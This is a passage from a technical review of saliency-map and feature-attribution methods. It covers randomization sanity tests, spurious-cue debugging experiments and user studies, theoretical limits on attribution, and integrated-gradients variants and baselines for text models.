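With 50 copies, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps from before and after randomization became much more similar, while the similarity barely changed for guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP. Noise had therefore improved the gradient methods' scores, as Binder and colleagues predicted. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging may not remove all the noise, but this evidence suggests that noise accounts for only a small part of the gap.

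The second version, Efficient MPRT, compares the entropy of the two maps instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy H from the share p_b of pixels in each bin b. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly across the bins.

H(E) = −Σ_b p_b log p_b

Efficient MPRT: (H(Ê) − H(E)) / H(E)

If a trained network's map has 90% of its scores in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is about 0.33. If randomization changes the shares to 50% each, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the test score is about 1.1. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so an accurate map of it should contain less information. This version needs only two maps per image and doesn't require choosing which layer to randomize first.

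However, the bins don't record where the scores are. If randomization moved all the high scores from a dog to the sky, the entropy would be the same and the test would detect no change. A map that kept the dog's outline but became grainier could do well on the test. Efficient MPRT therefore measures a different property from the original test.

It also changes the ranking. Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on two ImageNet classifiers and two small networks for digits and clothing. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, but no method was consistently the best. Random maps generally did worse than in the original test, as they should, but in some cases they still beat LRP, GradCAM and SmoothGrad by small margins.

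Hedström and colleagues checked whether each test's results stayed stable when they disturbed the images or weights slightly, and changed when they disturbed them severely. They scored the tests from 0 to 1, and one of the new versions scored highest in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of attribution methods. The winning scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original test. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.651 against 0.650.

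They also followed a suggestion by Binder and colleagues to randomize from the pixels upward. All the maps then changed more, including those from guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, and the SSIM gaps between methods shrank. This repair is questionable because those two methods depend on the lower layers, so randomizing these layers first will change their maps even if the upper layers have no influence. Detecting that fault requires randomizing the upper layers while the lower ones keep their learned weights.

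Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested passes the yes-or-no version of the test, because every map changed to some degree. Even a method that depends only on the first few layers passes by that standard.

### Competition among labels

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) changed the maps instead of the test. They calculate gradient times input for every class, not only the one the network chose. A pixel keeps its score only if the chosen class gives it the highest positive score or the lowest negative score of any class. All other pixels get zero. Suppose the network's answer is 3, and a pixel scores 0.5 for 3, 0.7 for 8 and −0.2 for 5. The pixel gets zero because it supports 8 more strongly. If its score for 8 were 0.1 instead, it would keep its 0.5.

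Comparing scores between classes makes sense only if the scores share a scale. They do in a ReLU network without biases, because Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition then has no bias terms, so each class's scores add up to its logit. Most networks have biases, but in VGG-19 the sum of the scores still rose roughly in proportion to the logit.

With random weights, no class has an advantage. Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel is then removed from the map with probability 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of classes. Their rule keeps a pixel if the chosen class has either the highest or the lowest score there, so 1 − 2/k is a closer estimate if the classes' scores are independent. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that still leaves 99.8% of the map blank. In a trained network, the chosen class often has a logit two to four times as high as the others, and more of its pixels stay in the map.

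The experiments went as this reasoning predicts. On VGG-19, the competition made the map of a bird almost blank when any single layer was randomized, and also at the first step of the cascade. Gradient times input kept the bird's shape throughout. On a digit classifier trained on shuffled labels, the competition removed the outline of a 3. Applied to LRP on VGG-16, it greatly weakened the bird's outline but didn't remove it entirely.

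The competition uses information that the original maps leave out, because the surviving pixels depend on how the network scores all the classes. But the near-blank maps come mostly from the filter, which would remove almost everything from any set of 1,000 unrelated noisy maps. Gupta and Arora didn't test whether the surviving pixels are the ones the network relies on. They call for checks that disrupt the network less.

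### How researchers used the test on images in 2026

The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the result. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) trained small transformers to classify medical images. These networks divide an image into 196 patches, calculate evidence for each class in every patch, and average it across patches to get the logits, so they produce a map as part of their prediction. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared maps for 28 images. The table gives some results, including those for RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes.

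| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| IG | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| GradCAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Cosine similarity showed almost no change in the built-in map, but the rank correlation was slightly negative, and the top patches overlapped about as much as expected by chance (0.10). The cosine similarity is high because the map is smooth and has no negative scores. For example, the maps (4, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.95 but a rank correlation of −1. Angelakis therefore warns against relying on cosine similarity alone.

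The paper also describes IG as the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures, the fourth being a distance between distributions. This doesn't fit the paper's own figures, in which IG had the lowest cosine similarity but more overlap in its top patches than any other method except attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers.

*FedXCrop* (2026) applies the cascade to a crop disease classifier, using 40 apple images. With the classifier layer randomized, GradCAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals, and SmoothGrad's had 0.75. Randomizing the next block raised SmoothGrad's correlation to 0.81, and it fell to 0.32 only when the cascade went further down. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that readers should interpret SmoothGrad's good scores for locating diseased areas with this in mind. This is a sensible use of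 the test, but the comparison with GradCAM is less secure because SmoothGrad averages away noise, and Binder and colleagues showed that less noise can raise the correlation by itself.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a looser version, which randomizes ten layers chosen at random and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. If the maps are signed, reversing every sign would count as no change. A second check shuffles the image's pixels and measures how much the map changes, but an edge detector would pass this check too.

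For each image, *Playing the Network Backward* compares its measure of how relevance travels through the network with the similarity of the finished maps. The rank correlation between them was never stronger than 0.19, so the similarity of two maps was a poor guide to how much the underlying calculation had changed.

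## Does passing the tests make a saliency map useful?

A debugging method has to pass the randomization tests, but passing doesn't show that its maps mark the right inputs. Take the linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 5x₁ + 0x₂ and a method that reports the weights in reverse order, giving x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 5. These scores change whenever the weights change, so the method passes as easily as the gradient does, yet its only nonzero score is for the input that the model ignores. Even a correct map is useful only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. Researchers have therefore planted faults in networks and checked whether the maps revealed them and whether people looking at the maps could find them.

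### Four planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network reached 97% accuracy on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with two templates. The first template gives all the importance to the background. IG scored 0.70 against it, the gradient 0.62 and guided backpropagation 0.58, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second template weights the first by the method's own map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods, including the two SmoothGrad variants, scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. The second comparison is weaker evidence because it partly compares each method with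 itself, but most of the methods did mark the background.

The maps helped much less with wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same training picture from a network that had learned its correct label and a network that had learned the wrong one. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so a viewer would have little chance of spotting the error.

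They also tested networks on kinds of images absent from the networks' training data. A digit classifier and a clothing classifier produced similar-looking gradient maps for a piece of clothing (SSIM 0.70), although the pixel rankings were unrelated (rank correlation 0.001). The fourth fault was randomized upper layers, which guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP again failed to reveal.

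In the human part of the study, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list played quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predicted breeds and its saliency maps, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG, three methods the researchers picked from those that had done better in the randomization tests.

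Participants firmly rejected networks with a random top layer or random training labels, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The planted backgrounds were a harder case. Each breed had its own background in the test photographs too, so the network had little reason to get the breed wrong, and the maps mattered more. The average ratings were:

| Maps shown | Sound network | Network that learned backgrounds |
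|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| IG | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People became more suspicious with the gradient and SmoothGrad, although some still recommended the faulty network. They rated the faulty network slightly higher than the sound one with IG, even though IG had scored best of these three against the first template. A method's score against a template is therefore a poor guide to how people will use its maps. The study had no group without maps, so it can't separate suspicion caused by the maps from suspicion caused by seeing, for instance, every beagle in front of a canyon. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people may rely less on predictions in tasks where they can't judge the answers themselves.

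Some more recent user studies ask people to rate saliency maps instead of using them to find something. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* showed 65 graduate students 60 pairs of images and gradient maps, and asked whether each map explained the decision sufficiently and made them trust it. Such ratings measure whether a map seems plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the model.

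### Cues that nobody suspects

In the birds and dogs experiment, the researchers tested maps against a fault they already knew about. An engineer who receives a finished network usually doesn't know what faults to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by a hospital's tag in the image. Would the maps reveal this to an engineer who had never thought about tags?

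They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The datasets were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. In training, each cue appeared only in images of one class. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every class and cue.

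Their template gives all the importance to the cue. The SSIM figures for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network with the template, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network with the template, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty network with sound network, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

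Guided backpropagation, which failed the 2018 tests most clearly, was the best at marking a known tag. But it also marked the tag most strongly in the sound network, which didn't use the tag. A method that partly reconstructs the image would be expected to do this, because a printed tag has sharp edges. A method can therefore highlight a conspicuous object without passing the randomization tests, but it must respond to the weights for its maps to distinguish a network that uses the object from one that doesn't.

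The other methods also produced false alarms. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the template slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). For the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35 on any dataset, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

The last row of the table covers the engineer's situation, in which the available images may not contain the cue at all. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps then give no clear warning. This follows directly for guided backpropagation, whose maps for the two networks were much alike. The other methods' maps did differ, with an SSIM below 0.4, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a planted cue, and argues that some explanations may reveal a cue that nobody suspected.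 But an engineer has only one network, with no sound copy to compare it with, and would still have to work out what any difference between the maps meant.

The paper's user study tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of the two groups was warned that the network might rely on a planted cue. Participants rated dog breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. Both groups gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps lowered people's confidence a little but didn't lead either group to reject the network, and the warning made no difference to the median.

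Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group had the warning and also results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if someone thinks to look for one. A third kind of explanation, which ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction, got a median of 3 for both sound and faulty networks.

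Later experiments gave different results on images that lack the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that mistook a sheep for a cow because of a coloured patch in its training data. The photograph of the sheep had no patch, so GradCAM couldn't show it, but a map of the most influential training image did. In the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the cue was a small white marker in the top left corner of every training picture of a car. The gradient map peaked in that corner on 96% of pictures with the marker and 56% of pictures without it. GradCAM's map peaked there on 100% and 92%, respectively.

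The marker's fixed position may explain why the textbook's result is so much better. If a marker in that corner always means "car", an empty corner is evidence against a car, and an accurate map could reasonably highlight it. A blur, or a cue whose position varies, has no fixed location for the map to highlight when it is absent. For the map to help, the engineer must also recognise that a bright spot in an empty corner matters.

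### One score, two opposite behaviours

These experiments cover particular networks, cues and methods, so a better method might still do well where the tested ones did badly. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on complete and linear methods (*PNAS*, January 2024) applies more widely, covering SHAP as well as IG. SHAP scores a feature by averaging how much the output changes when that feature is added to different subsets of the other features.

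Suppose a feature has the value 2 and the baseline is 0. The user wants to know whether the output will go up or down if the feature rises by as much as 1. Here are two possible models:

A(z) = z

B(z) = 3z − 4 ReLU(z − 1)

A and B both equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so by completeness the feature's score is 2 in both cases. But raising the feature from 2 to 3 raises A from 2 to 3 and lowers B from 2 to 1. B rises steeply at first, peaks at z = 1 and then falls, but the score reflects only the net increase from baseline to input. If the model also adds separate functions of other features, linearity keeps this feature's score at 2, so the other scores can't be used to distinguish A from B either.

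A user who sees the score of 2 and answers "up" with probability p is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. These always add up to 1, as they would for someone who tossed a coin without looking at the score. The theorem generalises this. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models for which "up" is true, and specificity is the lowest chance among those for which "down" is true. Then:

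sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof needs two further assumptions. The class of possible models must include functions that bend freely between the baseline and the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition, and B needs only one ReLU. The baseline must also lie outside the range of changes the user asks about, since otherwise bending the function would change the answer.

The same trick works for spurious features. The function z − 2 ReLU(z − 1) equals 0 at both 0 and 2, so the feature gets a score of 0, just as it would in a model that ignores it. But the output falls if the feature rises above 2. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a network ignores a spurious feature such as a hospital tag.

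The theorem is about what users can't infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as IG's scores do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

The theorem does not apply to several questions. In a linear model, a score of 2 for an input change of 2 means that the slope is 1 everywhere, so the user can predict the effect of any change. In a differentiable model, the gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, and here it is 1 for A and −1 for B. The user can also run the model again. Evaluating it at z = 3 is enough to distinguish A from B, though a model with more bends would need more queries. The theorem also does not affect the use of IG for its original purpose, which is to divide the change in output from the baseline among the inputs.

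Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that a model's gradient at one point is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. They assume a user who already knows the model's prediction at that point, and they call an explanation informative if it makes the set of models that remain possible less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels. The gradient doesn't do this because a function can have that slope at the point and bend away immediately afterwards.

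A limit on how fast the slope can change makes the gradient useful again. If the slope is 2 and can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, the output must rise by at least 1.5 over the next unit. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose how smooth a model is, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region. They analyze tabular data and leave the consequences for images to later work.

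*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can differ in which ones they rely on most, so no ranking can order every pair of features, agree with each model and stay the same across models. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about the world from a ranking, but it matters less to someone debugging one network, who needs the ranking to fit only that network.

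### Choosing the question first

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, defend a more limited use of explanations. They compare an explanation to a statistic such as an average or a p-value, which summarizes something complicated in a few numbers and is useful for only certain questions about it. Even trained scientists often misread p-values, so it is unsurprising that people misread attributions. They argue that "Which features are important?" is too vague a question, because different methods give different answers and there is no way to decide which one correctly captures importance. They want researchers to start from a specific question and design the explanation to answer it.

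One such question, suggested by the results on hospital tags, is whether a network relies on a tag that the user already suspects. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the tag and computing the map for the class that the tag indicates. A map of another class, or of an image without the tag, may miss the network's reliance on it. Even a bright tag does not prove that the network relies on it, because their experiments also produced false alarms.

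A more direct check is to add the tag to other images and count how many predictions change, which is how they sorted their networks into sound and faulty. This check requires no map and is close to the repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The remaining use for maps is to suggest what to test, but maps were weakest at this in the user studies.

Collecting many maps may help with that. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful regions, such as objects, and tabulates each region's average score over many images. In its experiments, the tables exposed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images, which a person browsing single maps could easily miss. The method still needs a region that corresponds to the cue, and a background blur or faint texture may not have one. *Discovery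 and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps by recurring spatial patterns, then intervenes on the regions they mark to test whether the network's performance changes.

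## How were gradient methods adapted from pixels to words?

Gradient methods suit images because they rely on small changes to the input, which are possible for a pixel's brightness but not for a word. Language models split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and identify each by its number in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are arbitrary, so tokens with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) therefore calls the gradient with respect to a token meaningless.

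Researchers instead take the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of values that replaces the token in the model's first step. These values can change smoothly. If e is a token's embedding and S is the logit of one class, backpropagation gives a slope ∂S/∂eₖ for each dimension k. The base version of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, has 768 dimensions per token, so a sentence of 20 tokens gets 15,360 slopes. The individual dimensions mean nothing to a reader, so researchers combine each token's slopes into one score. IG also needs a baseline that represents a missing word, and a path from the baseline to the real word.

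### The first uses on text

Denil and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the embedding in 2014 and added up the products. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) shows what this sum means. One can write a token as a one-hot vector x, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else. The embedding is then e = Mx, where M is the matrix of all the embeddings. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the 1 is:

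Slope for the token's own entry = Σₖ eₖ × ∂S/∂eₖ

Gradient times input, summed over the embedding, is therefore the plain gradient of that single entry.

In 2016, Li and colleagues used the plain gradient with respect to the embeddings. Later papers disagree about how Li and colleagues combined the embedding dimensions. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) report absolute values, while *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* describes a signed sum. Arras and colleagues applied LRP to text in 2016 and 2017 papers. They passed the class score down to the embedding dimensions and added up each token's shares.

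The 2017 paper that introduced IG applied it to two text models. The first sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. With a baseline of all-zero embeddings, the attributions mostly agreed with rules people had written by hand, such as "how many" for a number. Sundararajan and colleagues also found a possible new rule, "total number", and an odd one in which the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. The second model translated English into German. They attributed each German word's probability to the English words, and the probability of "Morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning". This network was so nonlinear that they needed 100 to 1,000 points on the path.

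They judged these results mainly by whether they made intuitive sense, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The finding about "charles" is more interesting because it was unexpected. Replacing the name with another would have been an easy test, but the paper doesn't report trying this.

### Turning hundreds of scores into one

Suppose a token's embedding has three dimensions, and IG gives them scores of +0.5, −0.4 and +0.1. The sum and the L2 norm, which is the length of the vector of scores, are:

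Sum: 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2

L2 norm: √(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.65

The positive sum indicates that the token counts in favour of the class. Reversing all three signs would change the sum to −0.2 but leave the norm at 0.65. The sum also preserves completeness, because grouping the scores by token doesn't change their total. Norms generally don't add up to the change in output. Some researchers use the mean, which ranks the tokens in the same order as the sum.

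*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* objects that a token's positive and negative scores can cancel across its embedding dimensions, so a token that contributes to the prediction may get a score of zero. For IG, that zero can be correct. If one dimension raises the output by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the token's net share of the change is zero.

A less obvious fault of the norm of such products is that it depends on the orientation of the embedding space's axes. For an embedding (1, 1) with gradient (1, −1), the products are 1 and −1, so their sum is 0 and their norm is about 1.41. If we rotate the space by 45 degrees and adjust the network so that its behaviour stays the same, the embedding becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient (0, −1.41). Both products are now 0, so the norm drops to 0 while the sum remains 0.

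For the plain gradient, the norm is a better choice than the sum. Adding up the slopes gives the effect of raising every value in the embedding by the same amount, and nothing makes that direction special. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) says that this sum doesn't make much sense and uses the norm instead, which loses the sign. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that the L2 norm of the gradient is the largest change in the logit, per unit of distance, that a very small movement of the embedding can cause. The norm therefore measures sensitivity, while the sums for IG and gradient times input measure contribution.

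The choice can change the results drastically. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used two multilingual models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the scores of English words with the scores of the matching words in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. The average rank correlations were:

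| Method | Mean over dimensions | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| IG | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.003 | 0.566 |

The last two methods have identical L2 results, probably because these models use a smooth function called GELU instead of ReLU. Guided backpropagation would then have no ReLUs to modify and would return the ordinary gradient. If so, its figure of 0.003 is the result for the signed mean of the ordinary gradient, which fits the argument that adding up slopes is arbitrary.

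Zaman and Belinkov take a high correlation to mean that a method is faithful, reasoning that similar inputs should get similar explanations. But a program that scored each word by its rarity would also produce similar scores across translations, without using the model. The table shows that norms are more consistent, which isn't enough to show that they are more faithful.

In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a BERT model classifies the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. The L2 norm of the gradient gives the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input gives it the lowest, and IG gives it a middling one. Someone checking whether the model associates certain names with good reviews would get no clear answer.

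When a model splits a word into several tokens, their scores have to be combined to give a score for the whole word. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) added up the scores of the three tokens their model produced for "unmotivated". This works well with signed sums because the total stays the same.

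### What stands for a missing word?

A black image is a valid picture with nothing in it, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the zero vector because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a word with no importance should have an embedding of zero. They acknowledged that the zero vector doesn't correspond to any valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reported no discernible pattern in IG's scores for a question-answering example and suggested that the zero baseline was the cause.

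Other researchers use the embedding of a special token. The padding token extends short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the unknown token replaces words outside the vocabulary. The mask token hides words that models such as BERT are trained to predict. Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to a word with a specific meaning, whereas the mask embedding is trained to stand in for any word.

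The mask made a large difference in Enguehard's experiments, where models classified sentences from film reviews in the SST2 dataset. One measure was comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the highest-scored 20% of the words. For IG on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, comprehensiveness rose from 0.251 with the padding baseline to 0.445 with the mask. (A later section discusses how far such deletion tests can be trusted.) Enguehard also reports a measure based on log-probabilities, but it is less suitable for this comparison because its values for gradient times input differ between the two sets of results, even though that method has no baseline.

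Aghababaei and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their model, based on a retrained version of BERT called RoBERTa, rated how goal-oriented a text was. They compared the zero vector, the mask, padding and the average embedding as baselines on four collections of texts. The differences were small, but the mask was consistently the worst on the deletion measures. They chose the zero vector, partly because the model's output at that baseline was usually closest to zero, which lets the user read the attributions as shares of the prediction.

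The best baseline also varies by that criterion. For a text of 25 tokens, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured an output of 0.05 with a baseline of mask tokens and 0.80 with one of padding tokens. The tasks and models differ too much for us to explain why the results conflict, so a result for one text model is weak evidence about the best baseline for another.

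### Does shifting the embeddings change the scores?

Kindermans and colleagues showed that shifting all pixel values can change IG's scores even when the network behaves the same, and a zero baseline for text has the same weakness. For example, a model might use single numbers as embeddings, with 0 for "the", 2 for "good" and 0.5 for the mask, and output the sum of the embeddings in its input. For "the good", the output is 2, and IG with a zero baseline gives "the" a score of 0 and "good" a score of 2.

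If we now add 3 to every embedding and have the model subtract 3 for each token, its output for every text stays the same. But the embeddings of "the" and "good" become 3 and 5, and with a zero baseline, so do their IG scores. "The" goes from no credit to three eighths of the total. With the mask as the baseline, "the" gets −0.5 and "good" gets 1.5 in both models, because the mask's embedding shifts along with the others. The padding and average embeddings also shift, so using either as the baseline gives stable scores too.

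In BERT, this change requires no new bias because the model adds a position embedding to each token embedding before its first layer. Adding any vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves each sum unchanged.

The problem is less likely to arise by accident with text than with images. People choose whether black is 0 or −1, but training determines where the embeddings lie, and nobody normally shifts them afterwards. The shift still undermines the argument for the zero baseline, because it moves the cluster of unimportant words from zero to the added vector, although the model treats those words exactly as before. The zero vector is therefore a reasonable baseline only if unimportant words in the particular model have short embeddings, which a user can check. A token baseline avoids this dependence, but the scores it produces aren't necessarily meaningful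 just because they are stable.

### Points that match no word

The points on IG's straight path between two embeddings generally don't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at these points may be poor evidence about the model, because it wasn't trained on such inputs. Completeness still holds, so the scores add up to the correct total, but how IG divides that total between words may depend on the model's output for inputs that don't represent words.

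Such points can still be meaningful to a model. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes experiments with points between the embeddings of related words. A model asked to repeat a "word" between "apples" and "bananas" favoured only tokens related to those two fruits. It treated a point between "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and its answer on whether that animal meows depended on the point's position. This weakens the objection, although points between a word and padding or zero may be less meaningful than points between two animals.

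Discretized IG replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. It multiplies the slope at each point by the step to the next point:

Discretized IG: Eᵢ(x) = Σₖ ∂S(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

The algorithm finds the points by starting at the word and working towards the baseline:

1. Look up the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one as the anchor. The "greedy" version takes the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in step 3, and the "max-count" version takes the one with the most dimensions already between the word and the baseline.
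3. Keep the anchor's values in those dimensions. In every other dimension, use the current word's value moved 1/m of the way to the baseline, where m is the number of points.
4. Add the adjusted point to the path and repeat from the anchor.

For example, the word might be (4, 4), the baseline (0, 0), m = 4 and the anchor (3, 5). The anchor's first value lies between 0 and 4, so it stays at 3. Its second value doesn't, so the algorithm replaces it with 4 − 4/4 = 3. The new point, (3, 3), is closer to a real word than an arbitrary point might be, but it still isn't a real word.

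Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three sets of film reviews, using padding as the baseline. On DistilBERT and SST2, the average distance from the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. They report better results than other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was sometimes tiny, and for RoBERTa on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, IG's comprehensiveness was slightly higher (0.149 against 0.148). People also ranked the new method's highlights above IG's, which is again evidence about plausibility.

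It's less clear that closeness to real words caused the improvement. The correlation between that distance and one performance measure averaged 0.32, but ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on IMDB, a set of longer reviews, choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary produced about 90% of the gain in log-probability over IG, so the search for neighbouring words added little there.

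### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard saw a different problem with IG's path: all the words move towards the baseline together, so the sentence in between could have a very different meaning. Sequential IG moves one word and keeps the others fixed. If x̄ⁱ is the sentence with word i masked, the score for dimension j of that word is:

Sequential IG: Eᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⁱᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

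The method adds up the dimensions and rescales the scores of all the words by a common factor. Its comprehensiveness on SST2, next to that of the older methods, was:

| Method and baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| IG, mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG, padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Discretized IG, mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
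| Sequential IG, padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential IG, mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

With the mask as the baseline, plain IG beat Discretized IG in all three columns and for all three models on the other two datasets. So the advantage Sanyal and Ren found for Discretized IG depended on the padding baseline. Sequential IG did best on SST2, but plain IG had higher comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB and DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes.

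Sequential IG is simpler than it looks. As Enguehard notes, completeness holds separately for each word:

Total for word i before rescaling = S(x) − S(x̄ⁱ)

This is just the change in output when one masks that word. Running the model once on the full sentence and once on each masked version would rank the words identically without any gradients, apart from errors in approximating the integral. So it is unsurprising that the method does well on tests that remove words.

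It also brings back the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve. With a zero baseline, it gives both inputs of the saturated toy network min(x₁ + x₂, 1) a score of zero, just as deleting them one at a time does. The same could happen with a review that calls a film both "great" and "wonderful", if either word is enough for a confident prediction.

This may explain why Aghababaei and colleagues found an improvement over IG only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. When several words are removed from a longer text, their effects are more likely to overlap. Sequential IG also took 4.7 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for IG. Enguehard needed around five days for 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT.

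### Keeping the path near the straight line

Sinha Roy and Kundu objected that the path of Discretized IG can wander, since each anchor depends on the one before. Their method, Uniform Discretized IG, marks equally spaced points on the straight line. Near each point, it chooses a real word as an anchor by the greedy or max-count rule, then adjusts the anchor as before. This lets the path bend towards words while keeping it near the line.

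On SST2 with DistilBERT, the new method's reported comprehensiveness is 0.389, against 0.301 for Discretized IG and 0.248 for IG. But the new method used the mask as its baseline, while the figures for IG are the same as those Sanyal and Ren published for padding, so the comparison changes both the path and the baseline. Enguehard reported 0.445 for plain IG with the mask, which is higher than the new method's score. The reviews and models may not match exactly, but the baseline could easily account for the whole gain.

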